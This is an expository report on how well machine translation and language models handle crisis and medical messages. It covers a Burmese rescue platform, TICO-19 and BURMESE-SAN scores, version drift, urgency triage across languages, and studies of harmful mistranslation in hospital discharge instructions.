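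Almost everything known about the platform comes from its developers, the Chinese embassy or Chinese state media. Foreign reports added little. The technology news site TechNode and the South Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily repeated the official figures, and Asia Business Daily's headline, *Chinese Rescue Team in Myanmar Overcomes Language Barrier with DeepL*, credited the wrong company.

The people who described the project also had reasons to present it favorably. Han used the seven-hour launch as proof that his university is right to teach translators to code. *国家关键领域语言科技创新赋能经济社会发展* (Zheng 郑, 2026), a China Education Daily report on a showcase of 100 language-technology projects, opens its case for such technology with the platform, which it presents as the first use of a Chinese language model in an international rescue.

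The account may still be true. Rescuers asked for a voice function and a map, which is decent evidence that crews used the site, since people don't usually request improvements to a tool they have given up on. It is only weak evidence that they understood the translations. The lack of complaints counts for little, because most users belonged to official teams and a Burmese family given a wrong instruction had nowhere to report it.

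It is also unclear how much better the platform was than what rescuers already had. Han acknowledged to Xinhua that other Chinese–Burmese translation tools existed but said that none was designed for rescue work. Timekettle was adding Burmese to its translation earbuds the same week, for online use only, according to its *Burmese Language Support Update*. Han's team published no comparison with any dedicated translation system. The 50 checked and recorded phrases were a clear improvement over a general app, but it is unknown whether DeepSeek's free-text translations were also better.

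### How well models handle Burmese now

The best evidence of how well models handle Burmese came almost a year after the earthquake. *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) tested dozens of models on seven Burmese tasks. The translation task used 850 general-interest passages in each direction between English and Burmese. Native speakers had redone the Burmese versions because the existing ones were poor. The researchers scored the translations with MetricX-24, a program that predicts human ratings, and converted its output to a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

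DeepSeek V3, which was available at the time of the earthquake, scored 72.9, and GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, scored 78.6. This ranking is the reverse of the students' choice, but they may still have been right, because they were judging rescue phrases, probably translated from Chinese, and Han has not said which versions of the two models they compared. The scores do suggest that any lead DeepSeek had may not have extended beyond that kind of sentence.

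Models have improved quickly since. DeepSeek V3.1, released about five months after the earthquake, scored 85.9, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest at 90.2. Companies have replaced all of these models, so a team starting today would probably get better Burmese than Han's did. But nobody has worked out what these scores mean for safety. A score of 90 does not mean that 90% of instructions are translated correctly, and Aung and colleagues did not count how often translations dropped a "not".

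Good translation also didn't guarantee that a model could do other things in Burmese. On questions about a short Burmese passage, DeepSeek V3 scored 15.8 and V3.1 scored 70.4, on a scale adjusted for lucky guesses. A team that turned its translator into a chatbot for survivors in March 2025 would have been relying on a much weaker skill. *DeepSEA* (Han, Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a newer test of 12 Southeast Asian languages, still finds Burmese among the lowest-scoring for question answering.

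The BURMESE-SAN scores also come from cleaner material than rescuers deal with. The test covers the standard Burmese of central Myanmar, which suits Mandalay but leaves out the dialects of Rakhine and the south-east. It includes no speech or Chinese. Burmese also has formal and informal varieties that can differ considerably in vocabulary and structure, and the test's instructions to the models are all in the formal variety, not the informal one that people use when calling from a collapsed building.

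## How current systems score on crisis texts and urgent messages

A responder choosing a translation tool needs to know how well it handles crisis text in a particular language. The best evidence comes from TICO-19, the set of pandemic sentences from 2020. Every language in it has the same sentences, so anyone can run a system on them and compare its output with a careful human translation.

### What TICO-19 contains

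Anastasopoulos and colleagues collected 3,071 English sentences, nearly all about COVID-19. Half come from Wikipedia and almost a third from six scientific papers. The rest are travel advice, news, announcements and 141 short phrases from medical conversations, such as "are you having any shortness of breath?"

Translators without Borders guided the choice of languages. Nine of the 37 are major languages that many people use as a second language, such as Arabic, French and Swahili. Eight more, including Bengali, Burmese and Urdu, have millions of speakers in Asia. The other 20 are "priority" languages, chosen because the non-profit was receiving many requests for them or because they mattered to partners such as the Red Cross. Most of these are African, and nearly all are low-resource.

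Professional translators wrote the first version, and editors with medical knowledge then checked every sentence. A second team reviewed 558 of the sentences in each language and sent work back until it rated above 95%. Somali, Dari, Amharic and four other languages needed several rounds, usually because a translator without medical training had misunderstood the English. Dinka translators were so hard to find that the team skipped the editing. Low machine scores in Dinka may therefore be due in small part to errors in the human translation.

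Only 104 of the 2,100 test sentences in TICO-19 are conversational medical phrases, so a TICO-19 score mostly measures how well a system translates encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. It is weaker evidence of how well the system translates an instruction like "Do not drink from the well".

### Seven systems in 36 languages

In May and June 2026, Bansal and colleagues ran the test sentences through Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and five language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. They had already tested Google and Microsoft in 2023 and 2025. The 2026 test covered 36 languages, counting the Eritrean and Ethiopian varieties of Tigrinya separately and leaving out Nuer and Congolese Swahili, whose files were damaged or missing.

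They use two cut-offs for a usable system, 30 on BLEU and 45 on chrF++, and call a system borderline if it passes only one. The BLEU cut-off comes from Google Cloud's rough guide, and the chrF++ cut-off comes from the NLLB team, which had used it in work on detecting toxic language. Neither is based on observing how people act on a translation.

Here are the best 2026 scores for eight African and Asian languages, with BLEU first and chrF++ second:

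| Language | Outbound | Inbound |
|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 37 / 62, usable (Google) | 48 / 68, usable (Google) |
| Lingala | 44 / 66, usable (Microsoft) | 31 / 52, usable (Microsoft) |
| Hausa | 29 / 53, borderline (Microsoft) | 40 / 60, usable (Google) |
| Pashto | 25 / 49, borderline (Google) | 43 / 66, usable (Google) |
| Somali | 18 / 47, borderline (Google) | 40 / 59, usable (Google) |
| Amharic | 13 / 36, unusable (Microsoft) | 38 / 61, usable (Google) |
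| Tigrinya (Ethiopia) | 7 / 25, unusable (Google) | 31 / 56, usable (Gemini) |
| Dinka | 4 / 25, unusable (Google) | 14 / 34, unusable (Google) |

All nine major languages have at least one usable system in each direction. Of the 19 priority languages tested, 14 have a usable inbound system by the published scores, although Bansal and colleagues put the share at only about half in their discussion. Only two, Khmer and Lingala, have a usable outbound system. Among African languages, only Swahili, Lingala and Arabic have usable systems in both directions. These gaps matter most for epidemics, which made up about a third of Africa's natural disasters between 1995 and 2022, compared with about a tenth worldwide.

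BLEU scores in different languages are not strictly comparable, so they exaggerate or hide part of the gap between directions. But chrF++ shows the same pattern, and Amharic's drop from 61 to 36 is too big to dismiss. A hotline could use Google Translate today to get the gist of Amharic messages, but it should not use it to write the replies.

### Khmer and Lingala

Khmer passes outbound partly because the researchers counted matching characters instead of matching words, which raises the score. They had to do this because Khmer does not put spaces between words. Burmese and Chinese have the same problem. Khmer's inbound score of 45 is sound because it was measured on English words, but its outbound score of 67 may not mean much.

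Lingala's result is also odd because Microsoft scored 44 BLEU outbound, while none of the other six systems scored above 16. Microsoft also did better into Lingala than out of it, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. Microsoft may have good Lingala text that its competitors lack. It may also have trained on some of the sentences it was tested on, since the whole test set has been free to download since 2020.

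Bansal and colleagues raise the possibility that Microsoft's Spanish system was trained on some of the test sentences. It scored 54 on the scientific sentences and 56 on the news, both of which come from public sources that developers could have collected, but only 33 on the medical phrases. They cannot tell from outside whether any company trained on the test, and with only 104 phrases the comparison is rough. Either way, the system scored lowest on the phrases closest to what a medic would say. An aid organisation planning to print notices in Lingala should first have a Lingala speaker read a few dozen of Microsoft's sentences, because the case for trusting them rests on one score.

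### Dedicated systems against language models

Google or Microsoft had the best outbound scores in 17 of the 19 priority languages. The exceptions were Kinyarwanda, where GPT-5.4 led on chrF++, and Nigerian Fulfulde, where every system was unusable. Inbound scores were closer. Gemini scored best from Sorani Kurdish, Oromo and Eritrean Tigrinya, and was usable for 13 priority languages, compared with 12 for Google and only six for Claude.

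The comparison is with cheap language models. Gemini Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku are their makers' small, fast versions, and the researchers turned off GPT-5.4's step-by-step reasoning to save time and money. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-mini had been slow and expensive and often returned nothing for low-resource languages. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI now sell newer generations, including GPT-6 and Gemini 4.

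Scores can change a lot from one model generation to the next. From Ethiopian Tigrinya into English, GPT-4o scored 14 on BLEU and GPT-5.4 scored 31, which moved OpenAI's models from unusable to usable for that language pair. The lead that Google and Microsoft held in mid-2026 may have narrowed since, particularly for inbound translation. For a team that must pick a tool immediately for a priority language and has no newer scores, Google Translate is still the better first guess.

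### What "usable" allows

Four people rated English translations out of 5 for Bansal and colleagues. A 3 meant the necessary information came through, though a reader might need to verify it. A 1 meant the sentence was incomprehensible or contained a critical error, such as a misleading mistranslation or one with consequences for health or safety.

Microsoft's Lingala translations, which pass the rule, averaged 3.6. The raters gave 76% of the sentences at least a 3 and about 7% (12 of 168) a 1, meaning a critical error. At that rate, a hotline office receiving 200 Lingala messages a day would get about 14 critical errors, and more if people text in slang and abbreviations. Hindi was much safer, with at most one critical error in 42 sentences. Gemini's Dinka was far worse, with critical errors in 38% to 60% of sentences, depending on the rater.

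The raters did not always agree with the rule. Gemini's translations from Eritrean Tigrinya and Lingala are only borderline under it, but the raters found 85% and 81% of them usable, a higher share than for Microsoft's Lingala translations. The rule's cut-offs reliably separate Hindi from Dinka, but they are too coarse to choose between two systems that score close to a cut-off. Persian, for example, misses "usable" outbound by 0.15 of a BLEU point, a difference no reader would notice.

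All the rated sentences were inbound, so the ratings don't show whether an outbound score of 35 means a family can follow a notice.

### Reading an earthquake leaflet in Spanish and Chinese

Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, tested outbound translations on readers. In October 2024 they had GPT-4o translate an 892-word earthquake leaflet from the Australian state of Victoria into Chinese and Spanish. They cut the text to 442 words, keeping the passages that had been translated badly, and showed it to 62 Chinese-speaking and 55 Spanish-speaking translation students, who answered multiple-choice questions about what they should do according to the instructions.

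The English leaflet tells people not to use a doorway, meaning not to shelter under its frame, unless they know it is strong enough to hold up the building. GPT-4o's Spanish translation used the word "puerta", which normally means a door. Only 44% of the Spanish readers understood the instruction, compared with 66% of the Chinese readers. Other Spanish readers thought they should not open a door, or should not walk through one.

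GPT-4o translated "Drop to the ground" into Chinese with a verb that can mean lying face down, and about half of the answers from Chinese readers got the position wrong. Spanish readers mostly chose a safe position. Another Spanish sentence told drivers to "proceed cautiously" after the shaking, and 73% took it to mean that they should stay parked and be careful. That misreading is harmless and may be better than the intended advice.

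On TICO-19, GPT-4o's Spanish scored 54 on BLEU and 73 on chrF++, far above the threshold. The leaflet test makes the translations look worse than they were, because the researchers deliberately grouped the bad passages together. They also did not give the questions to English speakers reading the original. "Do not use a doorway" is a strange instruction even in English, so some of the confusion surely came from the source text. GPT-4o would probably have translated "Do not shelter under a door frame" correctly. Ayvazyan and colleagues conclude that most of the effort should go into writing clearer English before anyone translates it.

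### Wrong language, no answer, blocked answer

A language model can fail in ways that its scores don't show. GPT-5.4 and Gemini both answered requests for Kurmanji Kurdish in Sorani, while the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini wrote Kurmanji. The mistake is easy to see if you know that TICO-19's Kurmanji uses the Latin alphabet and Sorani uses the Arabic one. A responder who doesn't know that could print leaflets that most people in the camp can't read.

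When Bansal and colleagues asked Claude to translate from Dinka, it declined 62% of the time, often adding that it had no reliable knowledge of the language. Gemini returned nothing for 55% of the sentences it was asked to translate into Dinka. The researchers counted these as failures, which is fair when measuring coverage, but in the field a refusal is the most useful output a weak system can produce, because it sends a nurse to find a Dinka speaker. Gemini did attempt to translate from Dinka, and it turned a sentence about antiseptic soap into an instruction to kill people immediately.

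Filters meant to stop hateful or violent text also blocked many of the English translations by OpenAI's models, although the originals were ordinary health sentences. For GPT-5.4, the filters blocked 27% of the sentences from Lingala, 18% from Luganda and 17% from Sorani. Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the filters misjudged good translations or caught bad ones, and both are plausible. GPT-5.4-mini turned a Dinka sentence about screening patients with fever into a statement that people are lazy, foolish and full of hatred, which a filter would be right to block.

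GPT-5.4's Luganda translations scored 35 on BLEU (usable) when blocked sentences were excluded, but 28 (borderline) when they were counted as blanks. The researchers accessed the models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, so people using the ChatGPT app may encounter different filters. Claude and Gemini did not block any sentences this way.

### Version drift

Version drift is a change in a tool's quality because its provider updated it, without the user doing anything. Google's Somali is the clearest example. Bansal and colleagues gave it the same 2,100 sentences three times and scored all the results with the same software:

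| Somali into English, Google | BLEU | chrF++ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–May 2023 | 37.6 | 57.5 | usable |
| April–July 2025 | 20.0 | 37.1 | unusable |
| May–June 2026 | 39.7 | 59.4 | usable |

An organisation that had tested Google in 2023 and approved it for Somali messages would have been reading much worse English in mid-2025, with no warning. Bansal and colleagues do not explain the decline. It could have been caused by a bad update, or by a fault limited to the weeks when they collected translations. They sampled the service only once a year, so they cannot show how long the problem lasted.

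Microsoft's outbound quality fell in 2025 for almost every language and mostly recovered in 2026. Pashto's chrF++ score, however, fell from 46.6 in 2023 to 37.8 in 2025 and rose only to 39.5 in 2026. The better tool can also change from one year to the next. For notices in Somali, Microsoft scored 53 and Google 46 in 2025, but a year later Microsoft scored 45 and Google 47.

Drift can also improve translations. Six months after their first test, Ayvazyan and colleagues found that ChatGPT had started to translate the doorway correctly as a door frame in Spanish without special prompting, though the problem with "drop" remained.

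Testing a tool before a disaster, as the Crisis Cookbook recommends for phrases and engines, helps less than it seems to because the result describes only the version running on the day of the test. A 2023 score for Somali would have been badly wrong in 2025 and about right again in 2026. Even a 20-sentence check on the day of use may give a responder more information than a thorough test from the previous year.

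### Models that stay the same

One way to avoid drift is to download a model and run it yourself. Developers of open-weight models publish the model's internal numbers, so anyone can keep a copy that changes only if its owner changes it. Ticona and Anastasopoulos chose such models for their tests partly for this reason. They add that a downloaded model works without internet, keeps survivors' messages off other companies' servers, and costs a predictable amount. However, someone has to know how to install it.

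In 2025 they tested NLLB and three language models on 30 of the TICO-19 languages. X-ALMA is a model adapted for translation, Aya-101 is one built to cover 101 languages, and Llama 3.2 is a small general model that officially supports eight. These are the average scores on their variant of BLEU:

| Model | Outbound | Inbound |
|---|---|---|
| NLLB (1.2 billion parameters) | 32 | 41 |
| Aya-101 | 22 | 33 |
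| X-ALMA | 17 | 10 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 7 | 14 |

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count roughly indicates its size. The dedicated system again scores highest, and every model scores higher on inbound than outbound translation except X-ALMA, which failed in most languages in both directions. Only NLLB's inbound average passes 40, the score Ticona and Anastasopoulos want for following a situation, and no average reaches the 50 they want for communicating with the public.

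The averages are more reliable than the scores for single languages, because some rows seem to be mislabeled. NLLB's outbound score is 45 for Nigerian Fulfulde and 6 for Latin American Spanish, which is very hard to believe for any system. Mixed-up labels would not change an average, but they make it unwise to choose NLLB for a particular language based on these figures. The comparison is also getting old. It used one of the smaller versions of NLLB, which dates from 2022.

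### The gas leak, rated in six languages

Ticona and Anastasopoulos tested whether a model sorts messages by urgency consistently across languages. They had a small ChatGPT model write disaster scenarios at different levels of urgency, picked 100, and used NLLB to translate them into 29 languages. Llama 3.2 then put each version into one of six categories, from Not Urgent to Critical, following instructions in the same language as the scenario.

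One scenario was a report of a gas leak, which said that evacuation and repair teams must go at once. Llama rated it Critical in English and Indonesian, High in Spanish, Medium in Chinese, Low in Marathi and Not Urgent in Amharic.

By contrast, the paper describes people's ratings as consistent across languages. Its claims about models and people are both weaker than they look, but if both are right, they are a strong argument against letting language models sort messages.

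The gas leak is one of four scenarios the researchers chose to print because the labels varied most, so it shows how bad the sorting can get, not how bad it usually is. The one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 is also far smaller than the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini. In more than half of the 30 languages, it failed to give a valid category for at least 80% of the scenarios. Even in English it sorted poorly. By the paper's percentages, it never used the bottom half of the scale, rating all 100 scenarios Medium or higher, including one about wind that might cause minor property damage.

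Machine translation caused some of the wrong ratings, but in two cases the model was at fault. The Chinese version of the gas leak message can be read as a leak of "atmosphere", which may explain its Medium rating. The Marathi and Amharic versions of the wind message omit its request for help with loose objects and trees. The Marathi version of the gas leak message, however, is accurate, including the word for "urgently", and Llama still rated it Low. Llama also gave a Low rating to a message about a tornado that had devastated a city centre, written in correct Spanish, a language it officially supports.

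The human side of the comparison is weaker still. Eight graduate students rated the scenarios, two each for Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi. Nobody rated the Amharic or the Marathi. The main evidence that the students were consistent is that, as a group, they used the categories in similar proportions in each language, but this doesn't show that they gave the same scenario the same label.

The paper also charts how labels changed between English and translation, with one panel for the students and one for Llama, but the caption and the text disagree about which panel is which. If the text is right, the percentages in the students' panel imply that only 17 of 100 scenarios had the same label in both versions, fewer than the roughly 22 expected if the labels were shuffled at random. If the caption is right, 37 did. Consistent raters would have matched more often in either case, and the most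 likely explanation is a mistake in matching up the answers.

One very small model sorted messages erratically across languages. This matters because a field office without internet might install a small model that runs on a laptop. The result is weak evidence about larger models. The closest evidence on those is a 2025 study by Khullar and colleagues, which Ticona and Anastasopoulos summarise. It tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 on real health messages in six South Asian languages, and the models did worse when people typed their language in Latin letters instead of its own script. Many people text that way, so an office could get good results on tidy examples and poor ones on the messages it actually receives.

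Translating every message into English before sorting it is probably better than asking a small model to judge Amharic directly, because inbound translation is now usable for most of the priority languages. However, translation errors carry over into the sorting. The volunteers in Haiti, who read the messages in Creole, agreed with each other on emergencies 94% of the time, and no software in these tests has come close to that.

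### Adapting a model to crisis texts

Most training text has nothing to do with disasters, so researchers have tried training models further on text that does. Castaldo, Staiano and colleagues (2026) did this in *Translating Under Pressure* to translate Italian emergency messages into simple English that foreign residents and tourists could follow.

The researchers started with 498 sentences of real Italian emergency communication and their English translations. A program then searched about 3.8 million other translated sentences, mostly from the European Parliament and Wikipedia, for the ones most similar in meaning. After checking samples by hand, the researchers kept 36,000 sentences and used them to further train a two-billion-parameter translation model. They then adjusted the model to favour plain English, using pairs of translations in which only one was plain.

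The crisis training made the English slightly easier to read but did not improve the translations by any automatic measure of accuracy. BLEU fell from 41 to 39, and the score from a program that predicts human ratings fell from 0.88 to 0.87. Castaldo and colleagues argue that the training helped in the next step, simplifying the English, because the model lost less accuracy there than one without it did. But the model without crisis training also wrote far simpler English, with a readability score of 74 against 46, so it may have lost more accuracy just because it simplified more.

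Simplifying lowered the quality of the translations. Two annotators rated the plain translations 83 out of 100 on average, against 95 for the ordinary ones. They found 213 errors in the plain versions of 250 passages and 56 in the ordinary versions. Most of the errors in the plain versions were minor, but the most common kinds were missing or weakened content. For example, a sentence about the "disastrous" impact of floods lost the word "disastrous". In a warning, weakened wording can affect whether somebody leaves the house. The test also did not closely resemble an emergency. The printed examples include a sentence about internet pollution, and nobody asked foreign residents what they would do after reading the translations.

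Another method needs no training. Ayvazyan and colleagues asked ChatGPT to list the features of the best warning texts in Chinese and in Spanish, and then to revise its earthquake leaflet to match. ChatGPT changed the Spanish "door" to "door frame" and a confusing Chinese "to-do list" to a list of safety steps. But it left the Chinese "drop" unchanged, and its new Chinese sentence about doorways was still ambiguous. Even so, 44% of the Chinese-speaking students preferred ChatGPT's revision to their own. It read more naturally, which makes such errors hard to catch.

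Extra training could in principle help more with low-resource languages. Ticona and Anastasopoulos report that, for Marathi and Irish, Lankford and Way got better results from NLLB with extra training on COVID-19 texts than from customised versions of GPT-4. But there is little text to train on. The Italian project could search millions of translated sentences and keep the 36,000 that most resembled emergency messages. Kanuri and Dinka have no such collection, and outside public health almost nobody has published translated crisis texts in any low-resource language.

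## Hospital instructions: what is known about harm from mistranslation

A reader who knows both languages can check whether a translated warning kept its "not", which automatic scores cannot show. Doctors have recruited such readers for more than a decade, mostly to check discharge instructions, the written advice patients take home about medicines, warning signs and return visits. Like the nurse's message about the well, these instructions are short and practical, and the person who writes them usually cannot read the translation.

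The researchers measured potential harm by asking reviewers to judge whether an error could injure someone who acted on it. They made the translations for reviewers and did not track what happened to patients, so their figures don't measure how often anyone was hurt. The best-known injuries come from conversations between people that involved no software.

### Willie Ramirez and the word "intoxicado"

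On 22 January 1980, 18-year-old Willie Ramirez ate a fast-food hamburger and collapsed that evening. His Cuban family thought the hamburger was to blame and told the emergency doctor in South Florida that he was "intoxicado". In Cuban Spanish this means ill from something one ate, according to *An Intoxicating Error*, Price-Wise's book on the case. The doctor took it to mean "intoxicated" and treated Ramirez for a drug overdose.

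Ramirez was bleeding into his brain. The hospital took more than two days to discover it, and he was left quadriplegic. *Legal Risks of Ineffective Communication* (Van Kempen, 2007) reports a settlement of over $71 million.

Other evidence also contributed to the misdiagnosis. According to an account quoted by Canopy, a language-services vendor, the physical examination pointed to an overdose at first. Ramirez's girlfriend had also mentioned that the two of them had been arguing, which would have fitted a deliberate overdose. But a doctor who knew he had not understood the family might have called an interpreter. This doctor saw no reason to, because he thought he knew what "intoxicado" meant. MITRE's *When Intoxicado ≠ Intoxicated* warns that even checking such a word with more than one translation system is not foolproof.

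Van Kempen also describes a 13-year-old girl in Phoenix who usually interpreted for her Spanish-speaking parents but was too ill to do so for herself. The hospital diagnosed gastritis and sent her home. The next day a doctor saw her with a 14-year-old friend interpreting, but she still went untreated and died of a ruptured appendix. Her case illustrates that having no translation also carries a risk, although doctors miss appendicitis in English speakers too, and an interpreter might not have saved her.

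### Google Translate from 2014 to 2021

In 2014 Sumant Patil and Patrick Davies of the Nottingham Children's Hospital used Google Translate to translate ten common medical phrases into 26 languages, and speakers of those languages translated the results back into English. Scientific American's *When Patient and Doc Speak Different Languages, Google Translate Can Help--or Hinder* reports accuracy of 74% for western European languages, 46% for Asian languages and 45% for African languages. According to The Irish Times' *An Irishman’s Diary*, "Your child is fitting", meaning having a seizure, became "your child is dead" in Swahili.

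"Fitting" in this sense is British usage, so the phrase was unusually hard for the software. Patil and Davies also did not test human translators, so the 45% has no human baseline. Google had replaced the software with a neural system by 2017.

Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, tested Google Translate's new system on 100 sets of emergency-department instructions, 647 sentences in all. Bilingual translators translated the Spanish and Chinese back into English, and two clinicians judged each sentence, with a third settling disagreements. They found 92% of the Spanish sentences and 81% of the Chinese sentences accurate, and saw potential for significant harm in 2% of the Spanish and 8% of the Chinese.

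Each patient takes home a page of six or seven sentences, so the Chinese translations contained on average one potentially harmful sentence for every two patients, and the Spanish translations one for every seven.

One of the errors that the clinicians called life-threatening was a translation of "Hold the kidney medicine". The doctor meant that the patient should stop taking it until they had spoken to the kidney specialist. The Chinese version meant "Keep taking kidney medicine until you talk to your kidney doctor".

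Many translation errors began with mistakes in the English text. One doctor typed "low back stain" instead of "low back strain". An English reader would correct this without thinking, but Google translated it literally, as a spot on the back. Of the 44 sentences with spelling or grammar mistakes, 11 became potentially harmful in Chinese.

*A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger et al., 2021) tested translations of 20 standard phrases into seven languages. Twenty bilingual volunteers from outside health care explained in English what the translations meant. The translations kept the meaning 94% of the time in Spanish, 67.5% in Farsi and 55% in Armenian, although only two volunteers judged each of the last two languages. For Spanish and Chinese, the volunteers' results almost matched those of the professionals in Khoong's study.

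In an Armenian translation, "ibuprofen" became "anti-tank missile", an error a patient would at least notice. An error in a Chinese translation was more dangerous. The original said that the patient's level of Coumadin, a blood thinner, was too high and that they should stop taking it, but the translation replaced "Coumadin" with "soybean". A patient who believed it would stop eating soybeans and keep taking the blood thinner.

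### Comparisons with professional translators, 2024 and 2025

Early versions of ChatGPT introduced a new kind of translation failure by inventing text. In *A Comparative assessment of ChatGPT vs. Google Translate* (2024), Rao, McGee and Seideman used both tools to translate two leaflets from a children's urology clinic. ChatGPT-3.5 got fewer Spanish sentences wrong than Google (4% against 18%) but more Vietnamese ones (24% against 11%). In Russian and Vietnamese, it replaced the last paragraph of the circumcision leaflet with made-up text. The English list of danger signs included fever, bleeding and pus, but the Russian version was unrelated to it.

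Brewster and colleagues compared translations of 20 standard children's discharge instructions by ChatGPT-4, Google Translate and professional services into Spanish, Brazilian Portuguese and Haitian Creole. In Spanish and Portuguese, both tools had low rates of clinically significant errors, similar to the professionals' rate, according to the American Academy of Pediatrics, whose journal published the study. In Haitian Creole, Medical Xpress (2024) reported potentially significant error rates of 33.3% for ChatGPT, 23.3% for Google and 8.3% for the professionals.

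The Creole percentages all fit a total of 60 ratings, which would make them 20, 14 and 5 ratings. If the total was 60, the gap between ChatGPT and the professionals is too large to be chance, but the gap between ChatGPT and Google could be. The professionals' rate was still 8.3%, so a disaster office that waits for a professional translator still gets some dangerous mistakes.

Kong, Fernandez and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate on emergency-department instructions in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (2025). Both translated at least 90% of sentences accurately into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, the review *Beyond translation* gives about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google. Kong and colleagues put the potential for clinical harm at 6% or less. Russian has a vast amount of digital text, so a shortage of training data can't fully explain its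 lower scores.

The most worrying figures come from Seattle Children's Hospital. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's dedicated translation system, which the hospital had chosen over a language model for fear of hallucinations. The study used 34 sets of instructions that the hospital had issued, divided into 148 sections. Professional translators scored the sections without knowing which versions were machine-translated. An error counted as "clinically impactful" if it could harm a patient or impair or delay care.

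| Language | Sections with such an error: machine | Sections: professional | Whole instructions: machine | Whole instructions: professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The category is broad and includes errors that would only puzzle a reader, such as an unintelligible word in place of "limping". That helps explain why more than half of the professional Chinese translations contained at least one such error. The machine had to match the professional translators, and its Somali translations fell far short.

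Microsoft's Somali translation had comfortably passed the chrF++ cut-off in Bansal and colleagues' 2025 test. The two tests used different texts, and perhaps different versions of the software, but passing one of the usual cut-offs in Somali clearly doesn't ensure that medical instructions will be translated accurately.

### Post-editing

In post-editing, a person who knows both languages corrects a machine's draft translation. Brewster, Tse and colleagues, in *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies* (2025), ran the most thorough test of it in medicine. They took 20 sets of instructions, averaging 75 words, that doctors at a children's hospital had written for particular patients, and translated each set three ways into Arabic, Armenian, Bengali, Chinese, Somali and Spanish. One version was GPT-4o's unedited output, one was that output corrected by a professional linguist, and one was a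 different linguist's translation from scratch.

The 42 evaluators were 12 linguists, 16 doctors and nurses, and 14 family caregivers, with six to eight people for each language. They did not know where each translation came from. Everyone rated meaning, the risk of clinical harm and overall quality from 1 to 5, and the linguists also rated completeness and fluency.

GPT-4o's unedited translations were worst in Armenian and Somali. In Armenian they averaged 2.4 for overall quality, against 3.6 for the professional translations and 3.9 for the post-edited ones. In Bengali and Spanish they were about as good as the professional ones. Across all six languages, evaluators preferred the post-edited version 46.5% of the time and the professional one 28.4%. Post-editing took 7.1 minutes per text, against 16.8 for professional translation.

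| Language | Minutes to post-edit | Minutes to translate from scratch | Overall quality of the post-edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armenian | 11.2 | 13.0 | better than professional |
| Spanish | 9.0 | 16.5 | better than professional |
| Bengali | 7.5 | 13.5 | better than professional |
| Chinese | 7.4 | 18.8 | similar |
| Somali | 3.9 | 21.0 | similar |
| Arabic | 3.5 | 18.0 | similar |

The edited translation beat the professional one in the three languages where editors spent the most time. With only six languages this could be chance, but the Somali result gives reason to doubt that. GPT-4o's Somali was among its worst output, yet editing it took under four minutes, and the linguists rated the edited version below the professional one for completeness and fluency. The editor probably accepted fluent-looking sentences that needed rewriting. The Armenian editing took almost as long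 as translating from scratch and fixed the problem.

A relief team that uses post-editing should therefore worry if the editing goes unusually fast in a language the machine handles badly. Brewster and colleagues hired certified linguists, whereas a bilingual schoolteacher could catch "drink from the well" but might not know whether a dose is right.

### Tests published in 2026

Mistranslation is close to a solved problem for Spanish. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 3.5 translate a random sample of 100 real instructions, using a prompt they had refined on earlier batches. Two doctors and two medical interpreters scored the translations for risk of harm, and the average was 5.0 on a scale where 5 is the safest score. One reviewer marked down one translation for its regional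 choice of word for "concussion", which the team decided was acceptable.

There is less evidence on smaller languages. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) compared the September 2024 versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate in Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional medical translators marked some of Copilot's and Google's translations as potentially harmful, for reasons that included mistranslated or unexplained abbreviations, and none of ChatGPT's. But the study used only four sets of instructions, so each tool produced only 12 translations. A tool that produced a harmful translation one time in ten would have more than a one-in-four chance of producing none in 12.

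Jue (2026) asked the translation team at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle to translate machine-translated phrases back into English without seeing the originals. The team found that ChatGPT and Google Translate had both produced nonsense and invented words in Amharic, Tigrinya and Somali. Jue calls the experiment small and gives no error rates, but the result agrees with the low outbound scores for Amharic and Tigrinya on TICO-19.

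The one 2026 study to test models from late 2025 had much more encouraging results. In *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translate 22 medical documents into eight languages and back into English. They then used a program called LaBSE to score how close the meaning was to the original, with 1 as a perfect match. Haitian Creole scored 0.955 and Spanish 0.954.

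This would be a large improvement on the 33% error rate of two years earlier, and some of it is probably real. But no human reviewer checked the Creole, and professional translations put through the same procedure scored only 0.92 to 0.94, below Claude's 0.987. Claude may already translate better than the professionals, but more probably it translates more literally, and literal translations are easier to turn back into the original English. On a different measure, which compared the output with professional translations, the low-resource languages scored significantly worse than the high-resource ones.

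Automatic scores are also poor at finding the particular text that needs correcting. In *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) had eight radiologists check DeepL's English translations of 310 German radiology reports. The radiologists judged about two-thirds of the translations good or excellent. One of the others had turned "Mehrsklerosierung", which describes denser bone, into "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system.

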